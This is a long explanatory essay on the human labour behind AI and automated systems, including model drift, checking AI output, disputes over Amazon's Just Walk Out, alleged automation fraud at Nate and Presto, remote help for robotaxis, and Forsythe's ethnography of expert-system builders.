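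Several cashiers liked the quiet spells, and one at a petrol station used the time to make drinks and stock shelves. The store manager on a military base was less pleased. He had asked for a third employee, and when the self-checkout arrived, his general manager joked that the machine was the third employee. Only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so the study describes the new work but doesn't show how many people lost their jobs.

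### When the data change

The airport robots' map became outdated when the building changed. Software that reads documents or X-rays can become outdated too, because it learned from old examples and new ones may gradually stop resembling them. Engineers call this *drift*, and the invoice reader is an example of the work it causes.

Maintenance starts with monitoring, because a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose that each month a clerk compares 200 of 10,000 invoices with the totals that the model entered. The model normally gets 2% wrong, so she expects about four errors, but one month she finds twelve. Chance alone would produce twelve or more in fewer than one month in a thousand, so something has probably changed.

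The next step is to find out what has changed. Software can help, for example by counting pages with an unfamiliar layout. Here, a supplier that sends 1,000 of the invoices has redesigned them. If instead the company now had to record totals without a certain tax, the pages would look the same and the model's confidence scores would be just as high. Only somebody who knew about the new rule could tell that the figures were wrong. Engineers often call a change in the inputs *data drift* and a change in the right answer *concept drift*.

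People then label several hundred of the redesigned invoices. If the rules changed, they would also have to correct the old labels, which would otherwise train the model to make mistakes. Engineers retrain the model on a mixture of old and new examples, because training on the new ones alone can make it worse at reading the old ones.

Finally, they retest the model on labelled invoices that it has not seen. The expected number of errors in a month might look like this:

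| Version of the model | Errors on 9,000 invoices with old layouts | Errors on 1,000 redesigned invoices | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| After retraining | 270 | 40 | 310 |

The new version makes slightly more than half as many errors in total as the old one, but it makes 90 more on invoices that used to cause less trouble. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and might reject the new version if those 90 errors affected the company's largest payments. If the company adopts it, the clerk starts checking samples of its output.

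Teams that build on large language models often skip retraining. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of 86 people working on AI agents already in use, found that 70% relied on ready-made models and steered them with written instructions. These teams can respond to drift by rewriting the instructions, which is much quicker than retraining. They still have to test the system after each rewrite and whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, even if nothing in their own business has changed.

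People do much of this testing. In the same study, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% let an agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams probably allow more steps now, because newer models can work alone for much longer. The percentages also don't measure how many hours people spend on this work, since a team that depends mainly on human evaluation might employ ten full-time reviewers or have one engineer briefly check the output once a week.

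Some of the 19 developers interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) said they relied on "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging whether the answers seem right. Many were moving towards more systematic tests. A systematic test can run without anyone present, but somebody has to write it and revise it when the product's purpose changes.

### Checking what the AI wrote

Most people who use AI in an office have to decide whether its output is good enough to use, even though they don't maintain the system. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, concludes from earlier research that the limiting factor is often checking rather than writing. Suppose a model cuts the drafting time for a price quotation from an hour to a minute, but checking the prices takes twenty minutes whether a person or the model drafted it.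 A faster model would still leave twenty minutes of checking, which a more accurate model could reduce only if the person trusted it enough to check less.

Checking involves various small tasks. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software engineering researchers. Respondents mentioned comparing answers with an ordinary web search and making sure that citations led to a relevant passage. One checked that text kept its meaning after a model rewrote it. Many replies were about duty, such as the view that "the human must make the final decision and take the responsibility". People who hold this view may still check less than they think they should when they are busy.

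When an AI system's output fails a check, somebody has to reformat it or redo the task. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), by one of the researchers who introduced the term "patchwork", reports that American government employees catch mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits and take over from chatbots that have confused members of the public.

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how AI changed the working day at a US technology company with 200 employees. Over eight months, Ye regularly observed work there and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that AI had intensified the work rather than reduced it. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch and in the evening,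 and kept several AI processes running while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

This finding differs somewhat from patchwork. Keeping an eye on several agents is observation work like the sorters', but much of the extra effort at the company went into new projects that employees had chosen and often enjoyed. They felt momentum while prompting but, looking back, felt busier and more stretched. Staff had broad access to AI tools, so the company may also have had more enthusiasts than most. The study is strong evidence that AI doesn't automatically give people free time, but weaker evidence about how long they spend fixing its output.

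Other research is more favourable. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI and the mix of their tasks did not detectably change. The saving implies that checking and redoing the AI's work did not use up all the time it freed. The unchanged mix is harder to interpret, because a record that lists "writing a report" as one task would look the same if half of the writing had become checking.

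### Is it a passing cost?

Given all these observations, the work could still be temporary, because new machines' faults diminish and staff learn to use them. A technician from the robot company told Kang and Fox that his biggest challenge was "getting people accustomed to the equipment".

Some of the work does end. Duke had to digitise its records, design the call procedure and train the first nurses only once, although new recruits would need training too. Better equipment can also remove a task. Moradi and colleagues mention that the clothing chain Uniqlo puts radio tags on its products, so customers no longer scan them. AI can reduce coordination as well. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* cites a two-year study in which users of code-completion software spent more of their effort on programming and less on project management.

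Other tasks continued long after installation. Nearly two years into the airport's trial, cleaners were still reporting stalls and spills every day. Two decades after self-checkout became common, cashiers were still correcting scans and checking identity cards. Target, Walmart and Dollar General had cut back on the machines, often citing theft and other losses. Software also changes after it works. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, describe digital products as in "permanent beta", released half-finished and then repeatedly repaired. The senior manager who looked after the airport's robots often didn't know when the company had updated their software.

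Designers can also repeat the same failures in one workplace after another. Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, argues that AI systems for fields such as school teaching, social work and home health care often oversimplify the job. Low pay and status make the work look easy, so developers leave out the difficult parts, and staff have to do them when the system fails. Experience with one such product won't help much if the developers of the next one also assume the work is easy.

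The total work of maintaining machines can grow even when each machine needs less of it. People who look after delivery robots clean their sensors, charge them and rescue the ones that get stuck at crossings or fall over. In Newser's *The Humans Who Keep Delivery Robots Running* (2026), the chief executive of Serve Robotics, which has about 2,000 robots, says, "They are the kind of jobs that scale with the robots." He has an obvious interest in saying that robots create jobs, but the work can increase even as robots become more reliable. If a company replaces 200 robots that each need one rescue a day with 2,000 that each need one every five days, the number of daily rescues doubles from 200 to 400.

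None of these studies timed the same task before and after an upgrade, so estimates of how quickly the work shrinks still depend largely on judgement. The airport's robots were early versions from 2020, so their stalls are weak evidence of how often a new model would stop. Work that makes up for a machine's mistakes should become rarer as machines improve, and a better invoice reader would misread fewer commas. But if the tax rules changed, it would still enter the wrong total until somebody gave it the new rule.

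## When is a person doing the task that the AI is credited with?

The clerk who fixes misread invoices works on the pages the model got wrong. If she typed in every total while customers believed software was doing it, the claim that AI reads the invoices would be false. Most disputed cases fall between these two, and people argue about them using a single percentage that can describe very different situations.

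### Live work, approval and later review

In *live work*, a person performs the task while the customer believes a machine is doing it, as with the "smart" cameras watched from Madagascar. In *approval*, the machine proposes a result and a person accepts or changes it before it takes effect. In *later review*, a person goes back over the case after the result has taken effect, to measure errors or to label the case for training. Williams and Miceli cite a 2020 paper by Tubaro, Casilli and Coville that has a similar division in its title, *The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator*.

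The *intervention rate* is the share of cases in which a person produces or changes the result credited to the system. Suppose a shop without tills has 1,000 visits in a day, and staff in another country watch video of 700 of those visits.

| Arrangement | What the staff do | Receipts they produce or change | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live work | Write 700 receipts from the video | 700 | 70% |
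| Approval | Check 700 receipts before the shop sends them, and fix 35 | 35 | 3.5% |
| Later review | Label 700 videos after the receipts have gone out | 0 | 0% |

The staff watch the same number of videos in each row, so the intervention rate is a poor guide to how much work people do. For approval, the rate also leaves out the other 665 receipts, which were right but still waited for a person. Reports of an intervention rate for approval should therefore include the review rate, which here is 70%.

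One piece of work can also belong to two arrangements, like the Indian annotators' verdicts on what shoppers had taken.

### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to work out what each shopper takes, and charges the shopper after they leave. The first shop to use it opened to the public in Seattle in January 2018. The best-known claim about the system is that in 2022 a team of roughly 1,000 people in India had to review about 70% of its transactions by hand. Moradi and colleagues state the claim this way and date the report to 2024.

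The report, Wayt's *How Amazon’s Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*, was older and more careful than that. The technology news site The Information published it in May 2023. Retail Insight Network quotes Wayt as writing that in mid-May 2022 the system needed "about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales", against an internal target of between 20 and 50. According to KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI*, a review could concern somebody who picked up an item and set it down again. A shopper can do that several times, so one visit could need several reviews. People looked at 70% of visits if each reviewed visit needed only one review, but 10% if each needed seven.

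Hardly anyone noticed the article until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its American grocery shops. Then the claim spread that people in India had been watching shoppers and ringing up their purchases. The Information complained that this distorted its story, which had reported that more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that *included* labelling footage and double-checking some transactions. The story had described later review and approval, not live work. EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025) still describes the workers as entering items "just like cashiers, but invisible".

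Amazon's denial was mostly about live work. "Associates don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts," Amazon wrote on its website, adding that staff label and annotate shopping data. That statement doesn't mention that people also approve receipts, which the company's own executives acknowledged. Jon Jenkins, the vice-president in charge of the product, said a team of "way less than 1,000" helped make sure receipts were accurate in a small percentage of cases, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024). Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* reports him saying that small shops with nearly identical layouts needed little or no human intervention.

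Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest answer in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said that somebody may need to verify low-confidence results, and that staff also study borderline cases to learn what would have raised the model's confidence. He agreed that Amazon had annotated "a significant portion" of the early transactions in its large shops, but said it had not done so while the receipts were being generated. He said the figure of 700 in 1,000 "sounds high", but wouldn't say what share of receipts people review.

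The two sides therefore agree more than the headlines implied. Both describe a mixture of later review and approval, but disagree about the proportions and the size of the team. They are also partly talking about different years and different shops. The best evidence that approval was once common is that customers often received their receipts hours after leaving, which KUOW attributes to reviewers checking the footage. If so, the reviewers checked those purchases before the receipts were sent. But we don't know what proportion of receipts were late, and a slow computer could also have delayed them.

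Amazon could settle this with records showing, for each visit, when staff opened the video, when the receipt went out, and whether the review changed the bill, broken down by shop type and month. A count of distinct visits would show what percentage of visits the "700 reviews" represent. Outsiders could partly test this by making several hundred purchases and timing the receipts. A cluster of long delays after complicated visits would suggest that staff were approving bills before receipts went out. In 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing its own Go and Fresh shops, but the system still runs in more than 360 locations belonging to other companies. Figures from 2022 are probably a poor guide to those locations.

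### Nate and Presto

Nate was a shopping app that let users buy from almost any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI filled in the sizes, addresses and card details. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him for fraud. According to its complaint (SEC, 2025), he raised more than $42 million while contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

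In February 2020 an investor's employee asked Saniger for the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time. In June 2021 an employee messaged him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

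Trying the app would not have exposed this, because Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them possible investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. Most employees could not have corrected him either. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, states that he restricted access to a dashboard of automation rates and called the figures a trade secret.

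In the autumn of 2021 Nate began to use bots, simple programs that can place orders only on websites for which somebody has prepared them. The intervention rate then fell, and a significant portion of orders went through automatically. The bots did not make Saniger's claim about AI any truer, because he had told investors that Nate's neural networks understood web pages as a shopper does. An intervention rate measures how much of the work people do, not what kind of software does the rest.

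When a news article questioned the technology in 2022, Saniger allegedly answered that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes the reply. That language describes approval and later review, but if the allegations are true, he was using it to describe work that people did live. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 both the criminal and the civil case were at an early stage, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November.

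Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system removed the need for human order-takers. In a January 2025 order, the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention, and that for a time the system had used another company's speech recognition. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed not to repeat the violations and paid no penalty.

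Presto had advertised that its system handled more than 95% of orders without human intervention. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Both figures could be correct if the first counted only interventions by staff in the restaurant. A restaurant owner who hopes to cut her own payroll might reasonably care most about that number, but it is nearly useless to an investor who wants to know whether the software works.

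### The engineers who supposedly posed as a chatbot

Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, became insolvent in May 2025. Posts and news stories soon claimed that its AI assistant, Natasha, had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot, which was easy to believe after the Nate case.

This claim isn't credible. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, interviewed former employees and reported in June 2025 that the company had built real AI tools on top of commercial language models. It also employed hundreds of developers to write customers' apps, as a software agency does. A person can't type a convincing chatbot reply, let alone pages of code, in the few seconds a user will wait. Former employees have a reason to defend their work, but the company's collapse has a better-documented explanation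 in its accounts. New management cut the estimate of its 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million.

Builder.ai had still exaggerated what its AI did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, that human engineers did most of the work it attributed to AI. That complaint is about how much of an app the software wrote, which is harder to picture than 700 people impersonating Natasha.

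Researchers draw a similar unsupported conclusion from statistics. Williams and Miceli conclude that hidden human labour is prevalent, citing an investment firm's survey of 2,830 European "AI start-ups" that found no evidence of AI in 40% of them. Some of those companies may have had people secretly doing the work, but others presumably sold ordinary software labelled as AI or had not built anything yet.

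### Cars and robots that ask for help

Robotaxi companies employ people who help cars from a distance. Whether those people are driving depends on what they can make a car do. In *remote driving*, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data connection. In *remote assistance*, a person answers a query from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a route. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, says that its staff only assist and that the car's software determines how to act on the answer.

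Advice from a remote worker can still determine what a car does. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider fell while reacting to the car. But a car that receives advice still detects pedestrians and can brake on its own, whereas a remotely driven car depends on a person to do both and on a connection that doesn't drop.

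At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer acknowledged that some of these workers were in the Philippines. The company later told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 workers were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. Tesla told him that its remote staff could drive a car themselves at low speed, as a last resort. Markey objected that the companies would not disclose how often their cars needed help.

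Waymo's staffing limits how many of its cars people could be handling at once. If all 70 workers were constantly busy, each with one car at a time, they could attend to 2.3% of the fleet. If half of the cars were parked or charging, that would be just under 5% of those on the road. So the claim that people in the Philippines are secretly driving Waymo's cars can't be true of the fleet as a whole. These percentages are maximums, and the actual share could be anywhere below them.

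How much human help a self-driving car seems to need depends on the unit. In 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, a competitor that has since closed its robotaxi service, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said the cars were getting help 2% to 4% of the time. A car that averages ten miles an hour and gets 36 seconds of help every five miles fits both descriptions, but it sounds much more independent when the help is given as a percentage of time.

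Remote workers have more control over some robots. When 1X began selling its humanoid household robot Neo for $20,000 in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter found that an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it live during every task the reporter saw. However, 1X had told buyers that its staff would operate the robot, with the owner's permission, for chores it couldn't yet do, and would use the recordings for training. Buyers might dislike having a stranger look around their kitchen, but they would know it was happening.

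EDRi's article also mentions robots in Japanese shops as an example of AI that "actually just has people operating it". Rest of World, a news site, reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each monitored about 50 of these shelf-stocking robots and took control about 4% of the time, for example when one dropped a can. A person performs the task at those moments, and the robot performs it the rest of the time. People may also have taught the robot its movements beforehand, but that is data work rather than operating the robot. *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* (Owens, 2026) describes a convenience-store trial in which people did this.

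### When does help make the claim false?

A claim of automation is false if, had the people stopped working that day, the system would not have produced the results as often and as quickly as claimed. By this version of the removal test, Nate's claim fails on the facts alleged, since almost no orders would have gone through. A claim passes if people only review the results later. If Amazon's annotators had stopped working, that evening's receipts would have been the same, although the model might have improved more slowly. A company that uses this kind of review can call its results automatic, but it can't claim that the system learns without human work.

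Approval is harder to classify because the answer depends on what happens to the cases that nobody approves. If the shop sends those receipts anyway and 3.5% of them are wrong, people are supervising a system that mostly works. If the receipts wait in a queue until somebody looks at them, the shop cannot bill those customers without staff, even if the staff rarely change anything. In either case, "AI prepares the receipts and people check the doubtful ones" would be accurate, and "no human intervention" would be false. The routine corrections that employees make on site should be judged the same way.

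No fixed percentage of human supervision makes a claim of automation deceptive, partly because rare help can be essential. Suppose a robotaxi needs thirty seconds of advice every 50 miles. At fifteen miles an hour, it is getting help for 0.25% of its driving time. But if the average trip is five miles, about one trip in ten includes a request, and without an answer the passenger might be stuck. "The car drives itself" would be a fair description of what the software does, but it would not be fair to say that the service runs without people.

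A power cut that turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025 was an accidental version of this test. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm first, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were slow. Cars stood still in the junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

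## What do AI developers leave out when they describe their own work?

Nate's founder allegedly hid the app's human workers deliberately. Most developers have no such secret, but they can still leave out a lot when asked what they do all day. The best-known study of this is Diana Forsythe's *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993). Forsythe, an American anthropologist and the daughter of two computer scientists, did long fieldwork in laboratories that built *expert systems*, a kind of AI that many companies were buying in the 1980s.

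### Turning an expert into rules

An expert system is designed to reproduce a specialist's judgement by applying explicit rules. MYCIN, for example, advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explained that the interesting behaviour of most such systems comes from knowledge that experts have put into words and engineers have stored in a "knowledge base". A separate program, the inference engine, applies the stored rules to each new case.

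The job of *knowledge engineers* was to get the rules from the expert. According to Roy's *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a history of computing course at MIT, they were usually graduate students who sat face to face with her and slowly converted her reasoning into a form the program could use.

Suppose a chain of garages wants a system that diagnoses cars that won't start. A knowledge engineer spends several afternoons with an experienced mechanic and asks what she checks and why. She says that if the engine turns over slowly and the headlights are dim, the battery is probably flat. He writes this down as a rule with two conditions and a conclusion, then asks about the next symptom. After some months he has several hundred rules. He tries them on old cases, shows her the wrong answers, and changes the rules until she is mostly satisfied.

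### What the builders called work

The people in the laboratories Forsythe studied used the word "work" to mean building systems, which included designing programs, writing code and getting it to run. Forsythe also saw them sit in meetings, answer messages, look for funding, train students and keep the shared computers going. They tended to leave these activities out when they described their work, and she called the omissions "deletions".

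She was often in the same meetings, so nobody was hiding anything from her. The case is closest to the background work that Star and Strauss describe in nursing. Much of what the builders left out easily passes the removal test. A laboratory would not have produced any expert systems without money, working computers, and someone to persuade busy specialists to give up their time.

Whether these omissions count as erasure depends on what claim the description supports. A researcher who tells a neighbour that she "writes programs for doctors" doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out staff meetings. But if she used the same description to plan her next system, she would probably promise too early a delivery date.

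### The knowledge cliff

Forsythe then argued that the way builders saw their own work affected the systems they built. The later steps of this argument have less evidence behind them.

Forsythe began with how the engineers studied experts. In a companion article, *Engineering Knowledge*, which Roy summarises, she described them as treating knowledge as something straightforward that an expert has in her head and a novice lacks. Asking the expert for it therefore seemed natural, and they relied on interviews. Most systems drew on a single person, whose answers stood for the whole field. An anthropologist would also have gone to the expert's workplace and compared what people did there with what they said. Forsythe could observe all this because questioning experts was part of the laboratories' work.

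Interviews can miss part of an expert's work. The mechanic may never mention that she chats with drivers about where they last bought petrol, or that she phones whoever serviced the car last month, because she thinks of this as just talking to people. An engineer who doesn't count such conversations as part of his own work is unlikely to ask about hers, so the rules will not contain them. Forsythe inferred this omission from the method of questioning. To show what a particular system lacked, someone would have needed to follow its expert around and compare the notes with the rules.

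Then a driver arrives who has put diesel in a petrol car, which no rule covers. After twenty minutes of trying to start the engine, the battery is low and the headlights are dim, so the system recommends a new battery with its usual confidence. A mechanic who had never seen this fault might still smell the fuel, and if not, she would at least be puzzled when the new battery didn't help. Builders said a system would "fall off the knowledge cliff" when it failed suddenly at the edge of its rules.

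The builders agreed that the cliff existed but considered it a purely technical problem. Forsythe suggested that their own unspoken assumptions were also responsible. The technical explanation is still a good one, because any list of rules ends somewhere, however well the engineer questions the expert. Bobrow and colleagues had already warned that rules often omit their own limits. The battery rule holds only if nobody has just spent twenty minutes draining the battery, which the program can't check.

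The two explanations are compatible and seem to explain different things. The rule format explains why the failure is sudden, since a program with only rules can't handle a case they don't cover. Selective questioning could explain why the system reaches the limits of its knowledge so early, and why it lacks some kinds of knowledge more than others. One could test this by building two systems for the same garages, one from interviews alone and the other from interviews plus a month of watching mechanics, and giving both the same unusual cars. If Forsythe was right, the second system would fail less often, but still abruptly.

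Observations from another laboratory offer some independent support. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) recounts how Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg watched engineers at a company design a program for scheduling meetings. Suchman and Trigg criticised AI's reliance on "pseudo-narratives", stories that researchers make up about how people work to fit the program's technical categories. Engineers who imagine the work in this way can describe it without interviewing anybody and leave out its social side.

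### Objections and a published quarrel

Roy thinks Forsythe blamed the engineers for a fault in their tools. He argues that because their systems could use only formal rules, the engineers naturally came to think of knowledge as rules. He adds that AI researchers outside expert systems knew better, and cites a 1993 article in which Randall Davis and colleagues accept that any representation of knowledge leaves things out. His argument about the tools is fair when applied to the interviews, because an engineer has little reason to collect what his program can't use. But it doesn't explain why the same engineers left out meetings when they described their own working day, which nobody was trying to turn into rules.

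The builders of expert systems may not have been unusual in discounting part of their work. Plenty of people come home after six hours of meetings and complain that they got no work done. But the habit would do more damage in expert systems than in most software, because building an expert system requires interviewing an expert, who presumably has the habit too. The engineer doesn't ask the mechanic about the phone call, and the mechanic doesn't think to mention it. This could help explain why expert systems failed when other software didn't.

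Not every builder held the views that Forsythe described. William Clancey worked on expert systems for teaching at Stanford from 1975 to 1987. In *Practice Cannot be Reduced to Theory* (1993), he wrote that "using a plan is not executing a program" and that explaining something is not reciting rules from memory. This is very close to Forsythe's position, published the same year. By then, however, Clancey had moved to an institute for research on learning and spent several years in an interdisciplinary community, so his example may show only that builders could change their minds in different company.

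James Fleck, a British researcher on technology, wrote the published response, *Knowing Engineers?*. It addressed Forsythe's article about knowledge, *Engineering Knowledge*, rather than her article about work. Engdahl describes a stark debate over whether to privilege the technical or the social in AI laboratories. Forsythe titled her reply *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*, so she evidently thought the dispute was partly about how science and technology studies (STS) treats her own field, anthropology. *Studying Those Who Study Us*, AcaWiki's summary of her collected essays, calls her "an unabashedly critical scholar" because of the exchange, and says a reader could suppose Fleck's criticism had prompted her later work.

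Finding out what caused the knowledge cliff requires a comparison like the one between the two garage systems, not a general ruling in favour of technical or social explanations. Forsythe's observations are good evidence of how these builders talked and questioned experts, and neither Roy's objection nor the title of Fleck's reply casts doubt on that evidence. Her explanation plausibly identifies part of the cause of the cliff, but observing the builders in their laboratories is not enough to establish it.

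### Does the pattern hold in machine learning?

Machine learning removed the step that Forsythe's argument depends on. Developers no longer have to interview a mechanic for rules if a model can learn from 50,000 repair records. The model might then learn the mechanic's unspoken knowledge as well, at least where it left a trace in the records, though a phone call to the previous garage usually wouldn't leave one.

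The method has changed, but *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define experts, argues that much work on eliciting experts' knowledge still treats it as a separate thing that one can extract and put into a system. The rubrics that lawyers and bankers now write for AI companies may rest on the same idea. A lawyer who lists what a good lease review must contain is doing roughly what the mechanic did for the knowledge engineer, and she can leave out the same sort of thing.

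Developers now also leave out the work on data. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as health and conservation. The researchers, all at Google, described data as "the most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI".

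They were particularly interested in *data cascades*, in which one problem with the data causes a series of others. Suppose a health project collects its training photographs with a new camera at one city clinic, and nobody takes the minute needed to write down which camera it was. The model does well in tests. A year later, rural clinics start using it with older cameras, the error rate rises, and the engineers spend weeks adjusting the model before anyone thinks of the photographs.

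*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* reports that 92% of the practitioners interviewed had experienced at least one such cascade, which would be 49 of the 53. It describes the cascades as invisible and delayed, but often avoidable. The figure counts practitioners, so it doesn't mean that 92% of projects went wrong. Most experienced people would also probably think of something if an interviewer asked whether data had ever caused them trouble.

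Sambasivan's own summary, *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (2021), adds that data work is often the lowest priority even though it can require collectors, annotators and developers, as well as database, legal and licensing teams. This low status may be one reason developers leave the work out of their accounts. But the finding differs from Forsythe's, because the practitioners in Sambasivan's study knew about the data work and could discuss its problems at length, while the builders Forsythe studied tended not to think of their meetings as work. Sambasivan's interviews are also five years old and predate the rush to hire doctors and lawyers as data workers.

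A more direct comparison comes from software engineering, where *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024) examined which practices were mentioned in interviews and in research articles. Labelling examples, or checking and correcting the labels, came up in at least half of the interviews but in fewer than 18% of the articles. Human involvement in evaluation came up in more than half of the interviews but in fewer than a tenth of the articles. So people who use machine learning do talk about this work when given the chance. Part of the gap may be harmless, because a team that reuses an existing dataset has no labelling of its own to describe.

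### Inside the computer-vision laboratory

Interviews can't show what developers fail to mention, so observation in machine-learning laboratories is valuable. Between 2021 and 2025, Engdahl, a sociologist at Lund University, followed researchers who teach computers to interpret images, mostly in university laboratories.

In one laboratory, researchers were developing new models, for example to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs. Engdahl found that they spent much of the day on what he calls "pipeline welding", or joining separate pieces of software until they run as one model. He treats this as articulation work, the coordination that Strauss wrote about. Even the researchers did not fully understand the finished models. They worked out together what a result meant and exchanged what they called tricks and hacks.

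Several laboratories had also formed a consortium to make a *benchmark*, a shared set of data and tasks on which developers compare their models. The data were videos of everyday activities that people filmed at home with head-mounted cameras. The laboratories first had to agree on which activities counted as daily life, how to record them, how to annotate the recordings, and what the tests should measure. Engdahl says that the resulting standards depended on less visible "alignment work" to hold the cooperation together. A developer who reports that her model scored 71% on such a benchmark relies on all of those agreements.

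The third part of the research concerns models that someone else has already trained. Scientists with doctorates were adapting them to purposes such as watching birds, measuring car emissions and planning radiotherapy. This took new data and labels, adjustments to the model, and calibration for the local cameras, which is similar to the patchwork at the airport.

Engdahl's research confirms that machine-learning developers do a great deal of coordination and repair. It is weaker evidence that they leave this work out of their descriptions, because he studies how they work rather than whether they describe it accurately. Words like "tricks" and "hacks" suggest that they discuss some of it freely among themselves. He notes that his focus on academic laboratories may be a limitation, since large companies have far more computing power and data.

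*The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) comes closer to showing how developers' talk differs from their practice. Moss spent nearly two years with applied machine-learning researchers, including those at a New York laboratory he calls Over the Horizon. In spring 2018 he sat in on a meeting to choose a product that would demonstrate a new technique. The team had to pick an *objective function*, the mathematical expression that a model learns to optimise. "Your objective function is subjective," a senior researcher called Markus told the others. He added that the more fully they described their objective, the easier it would be to automate everything else.

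Markus clearly knew that people choose the goal. But Moss argues that the objective function is one way researchers present their results as objective and authoritative. Once the team has written its choice as an equation, outsiders see a model that optimises something, but not the meeting where colleagues argued over what to optimise. If Moss is right, developers can leave out that choice without forgetting that they made it.

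### What is left when AI writes the code?

The builders Forsythe studied regarded writing code as the core of their work. Many developers now hand much of their coding to AI agents, so one might expect them to count other tasks as work, perhaps including some that her builders left out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. An engineer who used Claude for 59% of her work and could fully delegate 20% would share the other 39% with Claude, explaining, checking or redoing what it produced.

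Staff said they kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that call for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They expected this boundary to keep moving as models improved. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand a program they hadn't written. Anthropic acknowledges that its task categories can't show how people used the time they saved, which might have gone into reviewing Claude's output.

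One engineer built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. When surprised designers asked whether he had done it, he replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." He was being honest, since he said he couldn't have done the job alone, certainly not on time. But "just" plays down his repeated requests and judgements, without which the interface would not have existed. Forsythe's builders left out the work they did around programming, whereas this engineer minimised the work he did instead of programming.

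The study is a company's account of its own product. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* first asks for the respondent's name, then asks them to estimate, in bands of 20 percentage points, how much of their work involved AI twelve months earlier. The best Claude models of that August are well out of date, so staff can probably delegate more now.

Other researchers have watched developers use agents. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them for half an hour. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes sessions with 19 developers, who worked on their own tasks and then drew diagrams of how they supervised their agents. These diagrams are useful because researchers can compare them with what they just saw each developer do.

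*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) concludes that developers supervise an agent throughout a job, starting when they configure it and plan the task and continuing through repeated checks, largely with ad hoc practices that keep changing. Some of this supervision leaves no trace in the finished program. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent may run a command or read a password without either action appearing in the code that colleagues review later. Developers often click through the agent's requests for permission without much attention. A developer who describes her day by the code she delivered will leave out these approvals, which she may hardly have noticed giving.

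These studies concern software developers in general, who may work differently from the staff of an AI laboratory. Observing a 45-minute coding task would also have missed much of what Forsythe saw, such as meetings and the search for funding, so the studies are better evidence of the new supervision work than of these older activities.

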